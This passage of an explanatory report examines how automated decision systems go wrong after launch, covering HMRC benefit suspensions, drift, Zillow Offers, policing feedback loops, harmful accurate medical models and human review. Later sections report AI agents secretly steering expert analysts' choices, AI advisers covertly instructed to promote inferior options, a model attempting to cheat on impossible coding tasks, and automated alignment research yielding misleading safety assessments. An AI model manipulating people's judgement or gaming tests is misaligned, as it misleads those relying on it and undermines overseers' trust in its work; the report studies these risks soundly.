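The form made matters worse for many of these families. It had 14 questions in the pilot, but the new version for European travellers had 73 questions over 14 pages. HMRC had not tested this version or consulted its own customer-service specialists about it. HMRC believes that most families in the rollout received it, but could not give the auditors a number. Claimants had to find tickets, bank statements, a letter from the school and a summary of their medical records. In the autumn an HMRC spokesperson told The Detail that the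 authority was "confident that the majority of suspensions are accurate", but the final count showed that only 38% were.

### Corrections and a slower restart

HMRC reacted within two to four weeks after the problems emerged. At the end of October it stopped opening enquiries and trained the temporary staff to do a simpler payroll check. This check led it to restore 5,327 families' payments automatically by mid-November. It also apologised, gave people four more weeks to respond and let them confirm their eligibility by telephone. Of the cases in which it eventually found the family eligible, it had settled 76% by mid-November and 93% by the end of December. It could not tell the National Audit Office how long families had waited on average for their money. By April 2026 it had paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation, an average of about £63.

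The scheme restarted in March 2026 with a different process. Families now have a month to answer before HMRC suspends anything, and another month before it makes a final decision. HMRC again checks payroll records first. The matching includes ferry and Channel Tunnel records, and HMRC removes claimants from Northern Ireland who have travelled to Ireland and cases where the child was born after the absence. HMRC has cut the first form to 15 questions, many of them optional.

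At first, HMRC opened no more than 50 new enquiries a week, while a separate team checked every case and staff telephoned claimants to ask whether they understood the process. In late April it raised the limit to 100 a week. At that rate, the roughly 14,000 matches it had set aside in October would take almost three years to work through, so the larger savings depend on HMRC expanding the exercise again.

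### What the pilot justified

The National Audit Office called the use of travel data innovative, found that the pilot had shown its value, and urged HMRC not to let the experience deter it from trying new methods. Gareth Davies, who leads the office, blamed "missteps in implementing the first rollout" for the failure to balance detection against the effect on families.

The savings are considerable even after the mistakes. HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million, less than half of the £128 million it had expected in the first year, but it still expects longer-term benefits broadly in line with its forecast of £366 million over five years. The £60 million is about £6,300 for each ineligible claim, or four and a half years of payments for one child, so it includes money that HMRC believes it would have gone on paying for years. That is plausible because HMRC rarely hears from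 claimants, but it is a forecast of what would have happened without the rollout. HMRC has not yet worked out what the corrections cost.

The pilot gave HMRC good reason to believe that travel records, followed by a payroll check by experienced staff, would find many ineligible claims at a reasonable cost. It did not show whether the records would work without the check, with newly recruited staff or over five years of travel. To justify those changes, HMRC needed either another trial or a good argument that they would not affect the result. Requiring a new pilot for every small adjustment would make improvement very slow, but the check that HMRC moved had removed one in eight of the pilot's matches, so it clearly affected the result.

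The pilot was also weak support for stopping payments immediately, even though HMRC had done so throughout. HMRC took the 61% success rate as confirmation that the policy was right, but the other 39% of families it investigated, 1,411 in all, were eligible and lost their payments for a time. With the same process and results as the pilot, the 23,794 matches in the rollout would still have led HMRC to suspend payments to about 8,000 eligible families.

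Writing to families first and suspending payments a month later would have cost little. A month of Child Benefit for one child is about £117 at 2026–27 rates, so the delay would have cost roughly £1 million if each of the 9,010 ineligible families had one child, and under £2 million if each had two. HMRC could have recovered some of that as overpaid benefit. It could also have measured the difference during the pilot by suspending payments to a random half of the families immediately and writing first to the other half.

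## How does a system that worked at launch become wrong?

HMRC's results got worse after it changed its process. A system can also go wrong when its owner changes nothing, because the cases it receives or the circumstances behind them change. This drift takes several forms, and each needs a different remedy.

As in the hotline example, X is what a system knows about a case and Y is the outcome. P(X) is the mix of cases, or how often each kind turns up. P(Y | X) is the chance of the outcome for a given kind of case, which is what a predictive model tries to learn. Consider an invented lender whose model predicts whether applicants will repay:

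- **The mix of cases, P(X), changes.** The model misjudges 5% of employees and 20% of self-employed people. At launch, one applicant in ten is self-employed, so the error rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%. The lender then advertises to tradespeople until half its applicants are self-employed, and the error rate rises to 12.5%. The model is as good as it ever was for each kind of applicant.
- **The relation between inputs and outcome, P(Y | X), changes.** Energy bills jump, and people with a given income and given debts now default 9% of the time instead of 4%. Their application forms look the same as before.
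- **A recorded field changes its meaning.** The lender redesigns its form, and "monthly income" becomes take-home pay instead of pay before tax. Applicants are as well off as they were, but the model scores them as if they were poorer.

The lender could spot the new mix of applicants or the lower incomes within days by looking at the forms, but it would not discover the higher default rate until borrowers began to miss payments. Retraining on recent cases is a sensible response to a new default rate. It is a poor response to the redesigned form, because the model would train on a mixture of old and new forms and average the field's two meanings. The lender should instead convert the field's values so that they mean the same thing on every form.

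A data field can lose its meaning even if nobody redesigns the system. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) describes a system in which the service that supplied user profiles began to time out, and the software filled the gaps with old or default values. Because these values were in the right format, the eligibility rules treated them as facts. Wrong approvals rose for one group of requests, but the logs showed no failures.

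A fixed rule can also become wrong as conditions change. The benefits office's £50 threshold would flag more people every year as wages rose, even if their reporting was no less accurate.

### Zillow's house purchases

Zillow, an American property website, publishes the Zestimate, an automated estimate of a home's value. In 2018 it also began to buy homes for cash, renovate them and resell them under the name Zillow Offers. It closed the business in November 2021.

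The Zestimate was fairly accurate for its purpose. Zillow's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2021, gives a median error of 2.65% for homes on the market and 7.26% for other homes. That year Zillow Offers sold homes for $387,600 on average, and 7.26% of that is about $28,000. A website visitor can tolerate such an error more easily than a company buying thousands of homes. The company also needed to know what a home would sell for later, after the purchase, the repairs and the search for a buyer.

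Homeowners could refuse offers based on the forecasts, which made errors more expensive. Suppose two homes are each worth $400,000, and a company offers $380,000 for one and $420,000 for the other. Its average error is zero, but if the owners know the local market, only the second accepts, and the company overpays by $20,000 for the one home it buys. It can protect itself by lowering all its offers, but then it buys fewer homes.

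Zillow wanted to buy 5,000 homes a month. Investors who sued the company allege the following, according to a federal court's summary of their complaint that Zillow (2026) attached to an appeal. At first, an algorithm and specialist pricing analysts set the offers. By early 2021 Zillow was behind its competitors, so it began "Project Ketchup", in which managers raised the algorithm's offers by as much as 7%. Purchases more than doubled in a quarter. As part of the project, Zillow also cut the work it gave contractors and the rates it paid them. Many contractors took on less work or none, and unrenovated homes piled up.

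According to Law Street Media's *Zillow Offers Securities Suit to Proceed After One Claim Dismissed*, the investors alleged that Zillow missed its buying targets in June because its algorithms underestimated how fast prices were rising. If so, the extra 7% was a manual correction for drift that relied on prices continuing to rise faster than the algorithms predicted.

By autumn Zillow's offers were too high. Michigan Public (2021) reported that the company bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold 3,032. Zillow (2021) wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million that quarter because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for, and its write-downs for the full year came to $407.9 million. The part of the company that contained Zillow Offers lost $881 million before tax in 2021, but it had also lost $320 million in 2020, so bad forecasts in one summer were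 not its only problem.

Zillow's own explanation changed. On 18 October 2021, it stopped signing new contracts and blamed a backlog of renovations. Two weeks later, chief executive Rich Barton announced the closure and said that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated". Its annual report also lists capacity constraints, the pandemic, shortages of labour and supplies, and an unprecedented housing market.

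The investors argued that Zillow had praised its improved pricing model while managers were overriding it. On appeal, Zillow contended that it had first disclosed the manual increases on 9 and 17 November 2021, after the period covered by the suit, which implies that it did make them. In September 2025 an appeals court let the investors sue as a group. The Supreme Court declined to intervene (Wolfe, *US Supreme Court won’t hear Zillow’s bid to escape investor class action*, 2026), and three weeks later Zillow agreed to pay $212.5 million (Bishop, *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit over failed home-flipping*, 2026). If a court approves the settlement, no trial will establish how much of the loss came from the model and how much from its use.

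The company's figures allow a rough guess. The third-quarter write-down was about $31,000 for each home bought in that quarter, and 7% of the year's average selling price is about $27,000. Managers could therefore have caused most of the write-down if they had added the full 7% to every offer. But according to the investors, 7% was the most they added, and Zillow presumably hoped to do better than break even. So the forecasts of prices or costs were probably too optimistic as well. The two faults are also hard to separate, because managers who trusted the model would have had less reason to override it.

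### Patrols that shape the crime records

House prices would mostly have moved the same way without Zillow. In other settings, a system's decisions shape the data that an organisation later uses to run, retrain or judge it. This feedback loop can keep a system wrong even if nothing else changes.

Predictive policing software uses crime records to decide where to send patrols. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with one officer and two districts. Each day the officer visits one district and records any crime discovered there. In the simplest version, nobody records anything in the other district.

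Suppose the districts have equal crime, but the records show 60 past crimes in district A and 40 in district B, perhaps because the police used to spend more time in A. The software sends the officer to each district in proportion to its records, so the next recorded crime has a 60% chance of coming from A. After that crime, A's expected share of the records is

0.6 × 61/101 + 0.4 × 60/101 = 0.6.

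The same reasoning applies after every later crime, so the split stays at 60/40 on average however long the patrols continue. In any one run, A's share varies by chance before settling. Ensign and colleagues show that its final value is a random draw from a beta distribution set by the original counts. With starting counts of 60 and 40, A's final share falls between 50% and 69% in about 95% of runs. With counts of 6 and 4, the range is 30% to 86%. The final share depends on the old records and chance, and the districts' equal crime does not affect it.

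The error grows faster if the force sends every patrol to the district with the higher count. The officer then visits A from the first day and never visits B. After 100 more recorded crimes the records stand at 160 to 40, or 80/20, and after 900 more they stand at 960 to 40, or 96/4. Patrols are split 100/0 throughout, and the records move towards that split. A commander who checked the software's forecasts would find that the recorded crimes had happened where it predicted. Ensign and colleagues describe PredPol, a commercial system then used by Los Angeles and other American cities, as sending officers each day to the areas with the highest predicted crime.

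A small real difference in crime can also grow into a large difference in patrols. If police find a crime on 10% of visits to area A and 11% of visits to area B, Ensign and colleagues prove that patrols will eventually all go to B, even when they are assigned in proportion to recorded crime. On average, a visit to B adds slightly more crime to the records than a visit to A, which leads to more visits to B.

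This process can take a very long time. If the force keeps all its records and starts from 60/40 in A's favour, each district needs roughly 3,500 recorded crimes before B draws level. That would take about 65,000 patrols, or nearly two years at 100 a day, and reaching 90/10 would take vastly longer. A system that discards old records can move much faster, because A's initial lead fades. The proof is therefore better evidence of which way such a system moves than of where a real one will be after a few years.

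Ensign and colleagues also ran simulations with data from Oakland, California. The two regions with the most recorded drug crime had 609 and 379 past incidents. Based on estimates of actual drug use, the first region should have received 56.7% of the patrols. In a simulation of 1,000 days, in which each record had a 1% chance of disappearing every day, the first region ended up with all the patrols. Adding crimes that residents reported themselves, with equal weight, reduced the error but did not remove it.

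Ensign and colleagues propose discarding a larger share of the records from the places police visit most. With a 60/40 split in patrols, the force would ignore 60% of the crimes it discovers in A and 40% of those it discovers in B. New records then arrive at equal rates, proportional to 0.6 × 0.4 in A and 0.4 × 0.6 in B, so the old imbalance gradually shrinks. When they filtered PredPol's data this way, its simulated predictions fluctuated around the correct split but remained noisy.

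The remedy makes the generous assumptions that officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go and that residents report it equally readily everywhere. If officers search more people in A, the correction will preserve the difference. It also can't help with a district that the police never visit, just as weighting could not help the bank with applicants it always refused. And because the model holds crime rates fixed, it leaves out deterrence, one of the main reasons for sending patrols.

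### Predictions that change what they predict

The officer in this model affects which crimes the police record, but not how many happen. Some predictions change the outcome they predict, which researchers call performative prediction. Suppose an organisation uses a model f, and let D(f) be the data that result from using it. The model is at a stable point if no other model would fit D(f) better, so retraining on D(f) would return f. Perdomo and others studied under what conditions repeated retraining settles at such a point, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues note in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025).

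For example, suppose a bank charges more interest to people it considers risky, and the higher payments push some of them into default. Suppose also that the default rate is 5% plus half the rate the bank predicts. If the bank predicts 5%, then 7.5% of borrowers default. If it retrains the model and predicts 7.5%, then 8.75% default. With repeated retraining, both the predicted and actual rates approach 10%, where they match and retraining changes nothing.

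A stable point need not be a good one. At 10% the bank's forecast is exactly right, so an auditor would find nothing in it to correct, but half of the defaults result from the bank's own prices. The stable model also isn't the most accurate one the bank could use. A common measure of error is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counting a default as 1 and repayment as 0. At the stable point, this error is 0.09. If the bank predicted no defaults and priced its loans accordingly, 5% of borrowers would default and the error would fall to 0.05. The bank could not discover this by retraining, because each round compares models only on the data that the current model produced.

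A system can also have many stable points. When police allocate patrols in proportion to recorded crime, a 60/40 split between two areas reproduces itself on average, and so would a 90/10 split.

### Accurate predictions that harm patients

Van Amsterdam and colleagues asked how a medical prediction could harm patients and still look accurate after launch. In their main hypothetical example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to everyone with a certain end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour was growing, and reserves radiotherapy for patients with slow-growing tumours, who have the better outlook. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws the treatment from the patients it helps most.

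The table adds invented numbers, with 100 patients of each type. The last column shows the opposite policy, which would have spared the same number of people the side effects.

| | Treat everyone (before) | Treat slow-growing only (the model's policy) | Treat fast-growing only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survivors, slow-growing tumours | 60 | 60 | 58 |
| Survivors, fast-growing tumours | 40 | 20 | 40 |
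| Total survivors | 100 | 80 | 98 |
| AUROC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.59 |

The model's policy causes 20 additional deaths, yet the model's AUROC rises because withholding treatment from the group with the worse outlook widens the gap in outcomes between the groups. The better policy has the lowest AUROC of the three.

The formal setting is deliberately simple, with one treatment, one outcome and one feature, each with two possible values. Before the model arrived, doctors treated either everyone or no one. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model harmful if some group does worse than before, and self-fulfilling if its AUROC stays the same or rises. They prove that if a treatment never makes the outcome worse, and the hospital reserves it for patients with a good outlook, the model is self-fulfilling. If the hospital used to treat everyone, the model is also harmful whenever the excluded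 patients would have benefited. Both results hold regardless of how accurate the model was on past data. In their numerical experiments, harmful models could gain more than 0.1 in AUROC without extreme treatment effects.

Whether a rise in AUROC is good news depends on what the hospital did before. Under the same assumptions, the possibilities are as follows.

| The model directs treatment to | Earlier practice | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
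|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good outlook | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good outlook | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

The last row covers a common and hopeful case. A hospital gives a preventive drug to people whom a model identifies as being at high risk of a heart attack, and the drug works. Fewer of them have heart attacks, so they become harder to tell apart from everyone else, and the model's AUROC falls. A hospital that monitored only accuracy might withdraw a model that was helping to prevent heart attacks. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that this effect could help explain the poor results of the original Epic sepsis model. It could do so only to the extent that doctors had acted on the scores, and it would not resolve the disagreement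 over which patients had sepsis.

Calibration, or whether 40% of patients with a predicted 40% chance of survival do survive, is more informative here. In the radiotherapy example, the model goes on predicting 40% for fast-growing tumours while only 20% of those patients survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after launch has changed nothing that matters: either no group's treatment changed, or it changed only where treatment has no effect. Poor calibration after launch can therefore be a sign that the model has affected patients, for better or worse. (It can also be a sign of ordinary drift.)

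If a hospital responded by retraining the model, it would make matters worse. The new version would predict 20% survival for fast-growing tumours, which would be correct as long as the hospital left those patients untreated. Further retraining would then produce the same prediction, and checking the model's calibration would no longer reveal the problem.

Such a loop can also hide improvements in treatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical model that decides who may receive ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. If the model excludes stem-cell transplant patients because their predicted survival is below 10%, doctors won't learn that better equipment has since improved these patients' chances. P(Y | X) has drifted for transplant patients on ECMO, but the hospital no longer has any.

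These examples and proofs show that accurate models can do harm, but not how often they do. The mathematics doesn't yet cover the usual situation, in which a hospital already treated some patients and not others before it had the model. The definition of harm also covers only the predicted outcome, so it leaves out the benefit of sparing patients side effects. The basic pattern is still realistic. Van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that doctors use prognostic scores for small-cell lung cancer, such as the Manchester score, to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook. That is reasonable if treatment wouldn't help them, but, as in the tutoring example, a poor outlook doesn't prove that it wouldn't.

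### Rankings that follow easy clicks

Feedback can pull a system away from its purpose. Pandey, an independent researcher, describes a ranking system that was supposed to show people relevant and useful content but learned from clicks and other quick reactions. It showed more of whatever people clicked on, their clicks went into the next round of training, and the content became more sensational and repetitive. Clicks increased and the model's accuracy held steady, but measures of user satisfaction and retention gradually fell. The team took several weeks to notice, partly because other teams tracked these long-term measures and did so less often.

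In a second system, Pandey saw recommendations narrow to a few patterns that reliably attracted engagement. People scrolled away sooner, but the share who clicked stayed about the same. The team confirmed the problem after one or two weeks by measuring how varied the recommendations were and how many different creators each person saw.

These are one practitioner's observations, with no comparison group, so they can't establish how much of the decline the rankings caused. The proposed mechanism is plausible because a click is a proxy for usefulness. It may have been a fair proxy at launch, when the content had not yet been selected for its ability to attract clicks. Once the system had selected for that, a click was weaker evidence that someone had found anything useful, even though the recorded field was the same as before.

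## Do human reviewers catch the mismatch?

Laws and internal rules often require a person to oversee automated decisions, in the hope that the person will notice problems that accuracy figures don't capture. This person may have to approve each result, or may be able to override individual results by replacing them.

A reviewer can spot a wrong result without noticing that the rule behind it is wrong. In the imaginary benefits office, a caseworker who phones the cleaner can cancel her deduction, but the mismatch remains until someone realises that the rule is wrong for everyone paid every four weeks, including people who never objected. Australian tribunal members set aside Robodebt debts one at a time while the department went on averaging incomes.

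### Why single files hide a pattern

Organisations usually spread similar files among many reviewers. Suppose a system gets one class of cases wrong, 2,000 reviewers each handle 100 files a year, and a reviewer needs to see three of those cases before suspecting a pattern.

| Share of files in the class | Wrong cases in a year | Reviewers who meet at least three |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20,000 | 99.8% |
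| 1% | 2,000 | 8% |
| 0.2% | 400 | 0.1% |

In the last row, 400 people get a wrong decision and about two reviewers could notice why. The calculation assumes that files reach reviewers at random, so a specialist in one illness or one type of employer would do much better.

Reviewers can miss even a common error if the file looks right, as the cleaner's file does to anyone who checks it against payroll. They also seldom learn what happened to people afterwards, and they may never see the cases the system passed over.

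### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated result more weight than it deserves. It can lead people to follow wrong advice, or to overlook a problem because the system raised no alert.

Expert reviewers do not reliably catch the mismatch. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without computer-aided detection. The six most skilled readers were significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used the software, though six is a small sample. A plausible explanation is that they took an unmarked area as a sign that nothing was there.

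People may not know they have been influenced. The Transmitter describes another study, in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with altered prices. The agents had seven to nine years' experience on average, yet the listed price influenced them as much as it did undergraduates. The students admitted this, but most of the agents insisted they had relied on the property and their own judgment. An organisation therefore can't learn how much its reviewers defer to software just by asking them.

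Some deference to the software is sensible. If it is right in 95% of cases and an unaided caseworker in 85%, a caseworker who can't tell which results are wrong does best to accept them all, but the review then catches no errors.

### An AI agent and 50 expert analysts

An analyst can defer to software even when deciding what to measure. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* with 50 specialists in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) says they ran the test because people usually assume that an expert who hands work to an AI agent still makes the decisions that matter.

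The analysts worked for an imaginary farming cooperative that offered its members an advice service. The board was deciding whether to expand or discontinue the service, and would expand it if it raised productivity by about 3–4%, but had not defined productivity. Each analyst had to make four choices to reach a recommendation, each between two defensible options.

| Choice | One option | The other option |
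|---|---|---|
| Meaning of productivity | Output per hectare | Output per unit of operating cost |
| Method | Compare changes before and after farms joined | Compare farms directly, with statistical adjustments |
| Farms that count | Those that joined | All members |
| Weighting | Every farm equally | Larger farms more heavily |

According to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, enough to cross the board's threshold.

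Coin flips decided which option the agent would favour for each choice, and whether it would lean towards expanding or discontinuing the service. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, not alter the data, and change its mind if the data clearly contradicted its position. The analysts did not know about the coin flips.

On the four choices, analysts agreed with the agent 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. Zhang and Coston note that the figure was 92% for the meaning of productivity. Analysts were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option if the agent favoured it than if it favoured the alternative. At least 72% of the choices would therefore have been different if the coin had landed the other way. Among analysts who had already taken a side, 60% switched when the agent disagreed, 53 percentage points more than when it agreed.

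The agent's direct effect on the final recommendation was less certain. Herdagdelen and colleagues estimate it at 17 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.069, so chance remains a reasonable explanation. But in an exploratory analysis, the agent's leanings alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or discontinue, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. The agent may have had most of its influence through the technical choices, which a board would be unlikely to question.

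When Herdagdelen and colleagues asked the analysts to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. A manager who checked these explanations for human judgment could easily have mistaken the agent's arguments for the analysts' own.

Neither option in the experiment was wrong, so it does not show that experts accept bad advice. An analyst who sees two reasonable methods may sensibly let the agent choose. The agent also seems to have prevented mistakes. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports serious flaws in 6% of the analyses done with it and 55% of those done without it, with median times of 65 and 90 minutes. However, the comparison group was 11 people who had chosen to work without AI, so they may have differed in other ways. KIberblick's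 *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had begun, which is a minor concern for the 72-point effect but a larger one for the 17-point effect.

Even a harmless tie-break can become a problem if every team uses the same agent. If ten analysts independently chose output per hectare, a board would have some reason to trust the measure, but if all ten followed the same agent, it would have hardly more reason than if one analyst had chosen it. A second AI model could help reveal the problem. Bertran and others, whom Zhang and Coston cite, found that changing the underlying model changed the conclusions AI analysts reached from the same data.

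Expertise may help more when there is an error to find. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals with varying experience of data science used the same AI agent to complete a hiring test from a large American company. Participants who delegated more work to the agent completed more of the test but were more likely to submit invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's work, but they completed less of the test, so ranking participants by the number of tasks finished would have placed them below people whose answers were wrong.

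The people who receive advice may not notice a problem either. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes a trial by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and others in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about purchases or emotional difficulties. The researchers had secretly instructed some advisers to promote an inferior option. In the financial scenarios, these advisers raised the share of people who preferred that option by up to 38 percentage points, yet 79–87% of participants called them helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral adviser. Most faulty systems aren't designed to mislead, as these advisers were, but the result suggests that user satisfaction is not a reliable measure of whether advice is sound.

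### Errors that people and agents both miss

AI developers are considering delegating much more judgment to AI. Some propose that AI agents do more and more of the research into alignment, which means making AI systems behave as people intend. Each generation of agents would help establish that the next is safe. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, argue that the resulting safety assessments could be convincing but badly wrong, even if no agent was trying to deceive anyone.

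Researchers can't safely put a powerful AI in a position to do serious harm and see what it does, so they have to use proxies, such as tests of honesty, and judge how much these reveal about the behaviour they care about. Bowkis and colleagues argue that people make systematic errors in such judgments, and that an agent trained on human approval will therefore learn to repeat them.

Combining the results is also difficult. Suppose a safety assessment rests on ten studies, each with a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If all ten depend on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, that chance rises to at least 5%. Agents that share training data and internal parameters are likely to share assumptions too.

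Human researchers also share assumptions. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the ether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect automated research to be worse. Agents may make mistakes that no human would think to look for, produce more evidence than people can absorb, and eventually use arguments that people can't follow. Training agents for approval also removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves those they miss. And evidence that a safety assessment was over-optimistic may come only after a developer has released a dangerous system.

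The point about training is weaker than it looks, because reviewers can miss a larger share of errors without missing more of them. Suppose human researchers make 100 errors, and reviewers catch 80 and miss 20. If training eliminates nine-tenths of the errors that reviewers would catch and none of the others, agents make 28 errors, and reviewers miss 71% of them instead of 20%. But the number missed is still 20. Automation makes matters worse only if agents add new errors that reviewers miss, or if reviewers trust the work more because they find eight errors instead of 80. Both are plausible, and Bowkis and colleagues make a reasonable case for the first, but they measure neither.

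The examples of current failures are errors that people detected. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 45% of runs when researchers gave it impossible coding tasks, which shows that agents can produce misleading work, but not how much of it goes unnoticed. The farming experiment is more relevant because an agent settled most of an analysis and left few traces in the experts' accounts. However, it did so because the researchers had told it which side to take, and the task took about an hour. The argument is a good reason not to treat human approval as proof that automated research is sound, but it does not establish that such research will contain more serious errors than human research.

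### Wrong risk scores in Allegheny County

Reviewers are better able to catch the mismatch when they have information that the software lacks. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers on a child-welfare hotline decide which calls the county should investigate. Since 2016 the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given them a risk score from 1 to 20, based largely on the chance that the authorities will later remove the child from home. The county investigates the highest-scoring calls by default, and workers need a supervisor's approval to make an exception.

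After the launch, a technical glitch miscalculated some of the model's inputs, so workers saw some scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, treated the glitch as a natural experiment. They calculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the displayed scores and the decisions that followed. If workers had simply followed the displayed scores, the correct scores, which they never saw, would have made no difference to their decisions.

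Workers departed from the tool's recommendation more often when the displayed score was wrong than when it was right, even when doing so required a supervisor's approval. Their decisions had changed after the tool was introduced, so they were not simply ignoring it. They could also talk to callers and look up a family's history, and they probably learned some of what the glitch had hidden that way.

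The study is a limited test of human review. The glitch did not affect calls at random, so the affected calls may have differed from the others in ways that made workers more cautious. A "wrong" score means one that differed from what the model should have produced, and even the correct score was only a prediction. The workers went against wrong scores more often than right ones, but they did not catch every error.

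More importantly, the glitch was a bug that made the tool misread its inputs. Workers could see that a score did not suit a particular family without knowing why, so their decisions do not show that anyone had identified the bug. If the tool had instead predicted the wrong outcome for every family, its scores might have agreed with the files well enough to raise no suspicion.

Staff can still suspect that a target is wrong. Zhang and Coston cite research by Kawakami and others, who interviewed and observed child-welfare workers. The workers' use of algorithmic advice depended partly on whether its predictions seemed to match the aims of the decision. For example, a worker who thinks a tool predicts too far ahead may give its score less weight when a child could be in danger tonight. But the tool's owners won't learn from one overridden score that the target is wrong.

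### When discretion makes decisions worse

A reviewer who corrects some errors will also introduce others. For a yes-or-no decision, let e be the share of the system's results that are wrong, q the share of those that reviewers correct, and r the share of right results that reviewers change to wrong ones. After review, the error rate is

e(1 − q) + (1 − e)r,

so review reduces errors only if eq > (1 − e)r. If 5% of results are wrong and reviewers correct 60% of those, they do more harm than good once they spoil more than about 3% of the right results. The better the system, the fewer mistakes reviewers can afford.

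Bail judges often fail this test. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied American judges who could override an algorithm's advice on whether to release defendants before trial. It compared each judge with the algorithm at the same overall release rate, relying on the nearly random assignment of cases to judges, as Kleinberg and colleagues had in their work on bail.

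90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have when they overrode it, and most of those did no better than if they had chosen at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. The evidence suggests that these judges made better use of information the algorithm lacked and reacted less strongly to striking details of a case. Overall, though, allowing every judge to override the algorithm made decisions less accurate.

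Angelova, Dobbie and Yang measured accuracy by misconduct before trial, which was also what the algorithm predicted. That measure is fair if bail decisions are meant only to prevent misconduct. But if a judge releases someone because jail would leave three children without a parent, and the person then misses a court date, the study counts the release as an error. It can't show whether the law should give any weight to the effect on the children.

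The case for overrides is also much stronger where a system has a mismatch. If the system is wrong in 80% of cases in a small class, reviewers who correct 60% of those errors improve accuracy in the class even if they overturn every correct decision in it. The system's overall accuracy is therefore a poor reason to ban overrides in that class, but an organisation that hasn't identified the class doesn't know where to allow them.

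### Australia's aged-care assessments

In November 2025 Australia sharply restricted human overrides in a system that decides how much help older people receive at home. Its Support at Home programme began on 1 November under a new Aged Care Act and pays for services that help people continue to live independently. An assessor interviews the applicant and enters the answers in a digital questionnaire, the Integrated Assessment Tool. One algorithm uses the answers to assign a funding level, and another assigns a priority category. An official called an assessment delegate then makes the formal decision.

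According to papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom-of-information law, the questionnaire includes 11 clinically validated instruments, for example for mobility, cognition and depression. Assessors use those that apply to the person, and their clinical judgment affects which ones they choose and how they record the answers. The rules then prescribe how the answers become a funding level.

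On 31 October, the day before the programme began, the department prepared to tell assessment organisations about a new edition of their manual. The new edition restricted overrides to recommendations for certain short-term services, such as restorative or end-of-life care, and for residential care without continuing support at home. Assessors were not to use them to change someone's continuing home support, for example from level 3 to level 4. The department called this a clarification, but its talking points described the permitted circumstances as "now limited".

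A delegate who believes level 3 is too low can therefore see the error but has no power to correct it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman later concluded that the law itself gives assessors no authority to replace the system's decisions, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026).

The department argues that standard assessments keep decisions consistent, and they are meant to give people with similar needs similar support wherever they live. Funding is limited, so if some assessors routinely raised their clients by a level, those clients would get more support and people still waiting would get less. This concern is reasonable, since most of the judges' overrides in the bail study made decisions worse. But it justifies a ban only if the tool's own levels are reasonably accurate.

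### What the aged-care trials tested

As evidence that the algorithm is sound, the department cites 22,002 assessments from a three-month trial that began in April 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 that informed later changes. The department commissioned Taylor Fry, an Australian consultancy, to review the trial data, and the released papers include its report.

Taylor Fry was mainly asked whether the data could support a classification system that would run alongside funding assessments in 2024–25, without determining funding directly. It advised that it was prudent to run such a system for a time before letting it affect funding. It treated the option of leaving the final decision to a person as an important part of its opinion. Its scope did not include the modelling or whether the system would work well enough to remove that person. It urged the department to validate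 the data further and not to rely on its opinion alone.

Although the trial was large, it collected little information about some conditions. Fewer than 3% of participants (under about 660 people) completed each of two scales for incontinence and one for depression. Taylor Fry thought this was probably because few participants met the criteria for using them. Few assessors used the cognition tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them that the tests were important. A model can have enough data on the typical applicant but too little on people with unusual combinations of needs.

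The Ombudsman added that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Much like HMRC with its Child Benefit pilot, the department had tested one process and then introduced another. The 200,000 later assessments record the answers people gave and the levels the algorithm would assign, so even that many can't show that the levels were right. Someone would have to establish independently what those people needed.

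### Complaints about the assessment tool

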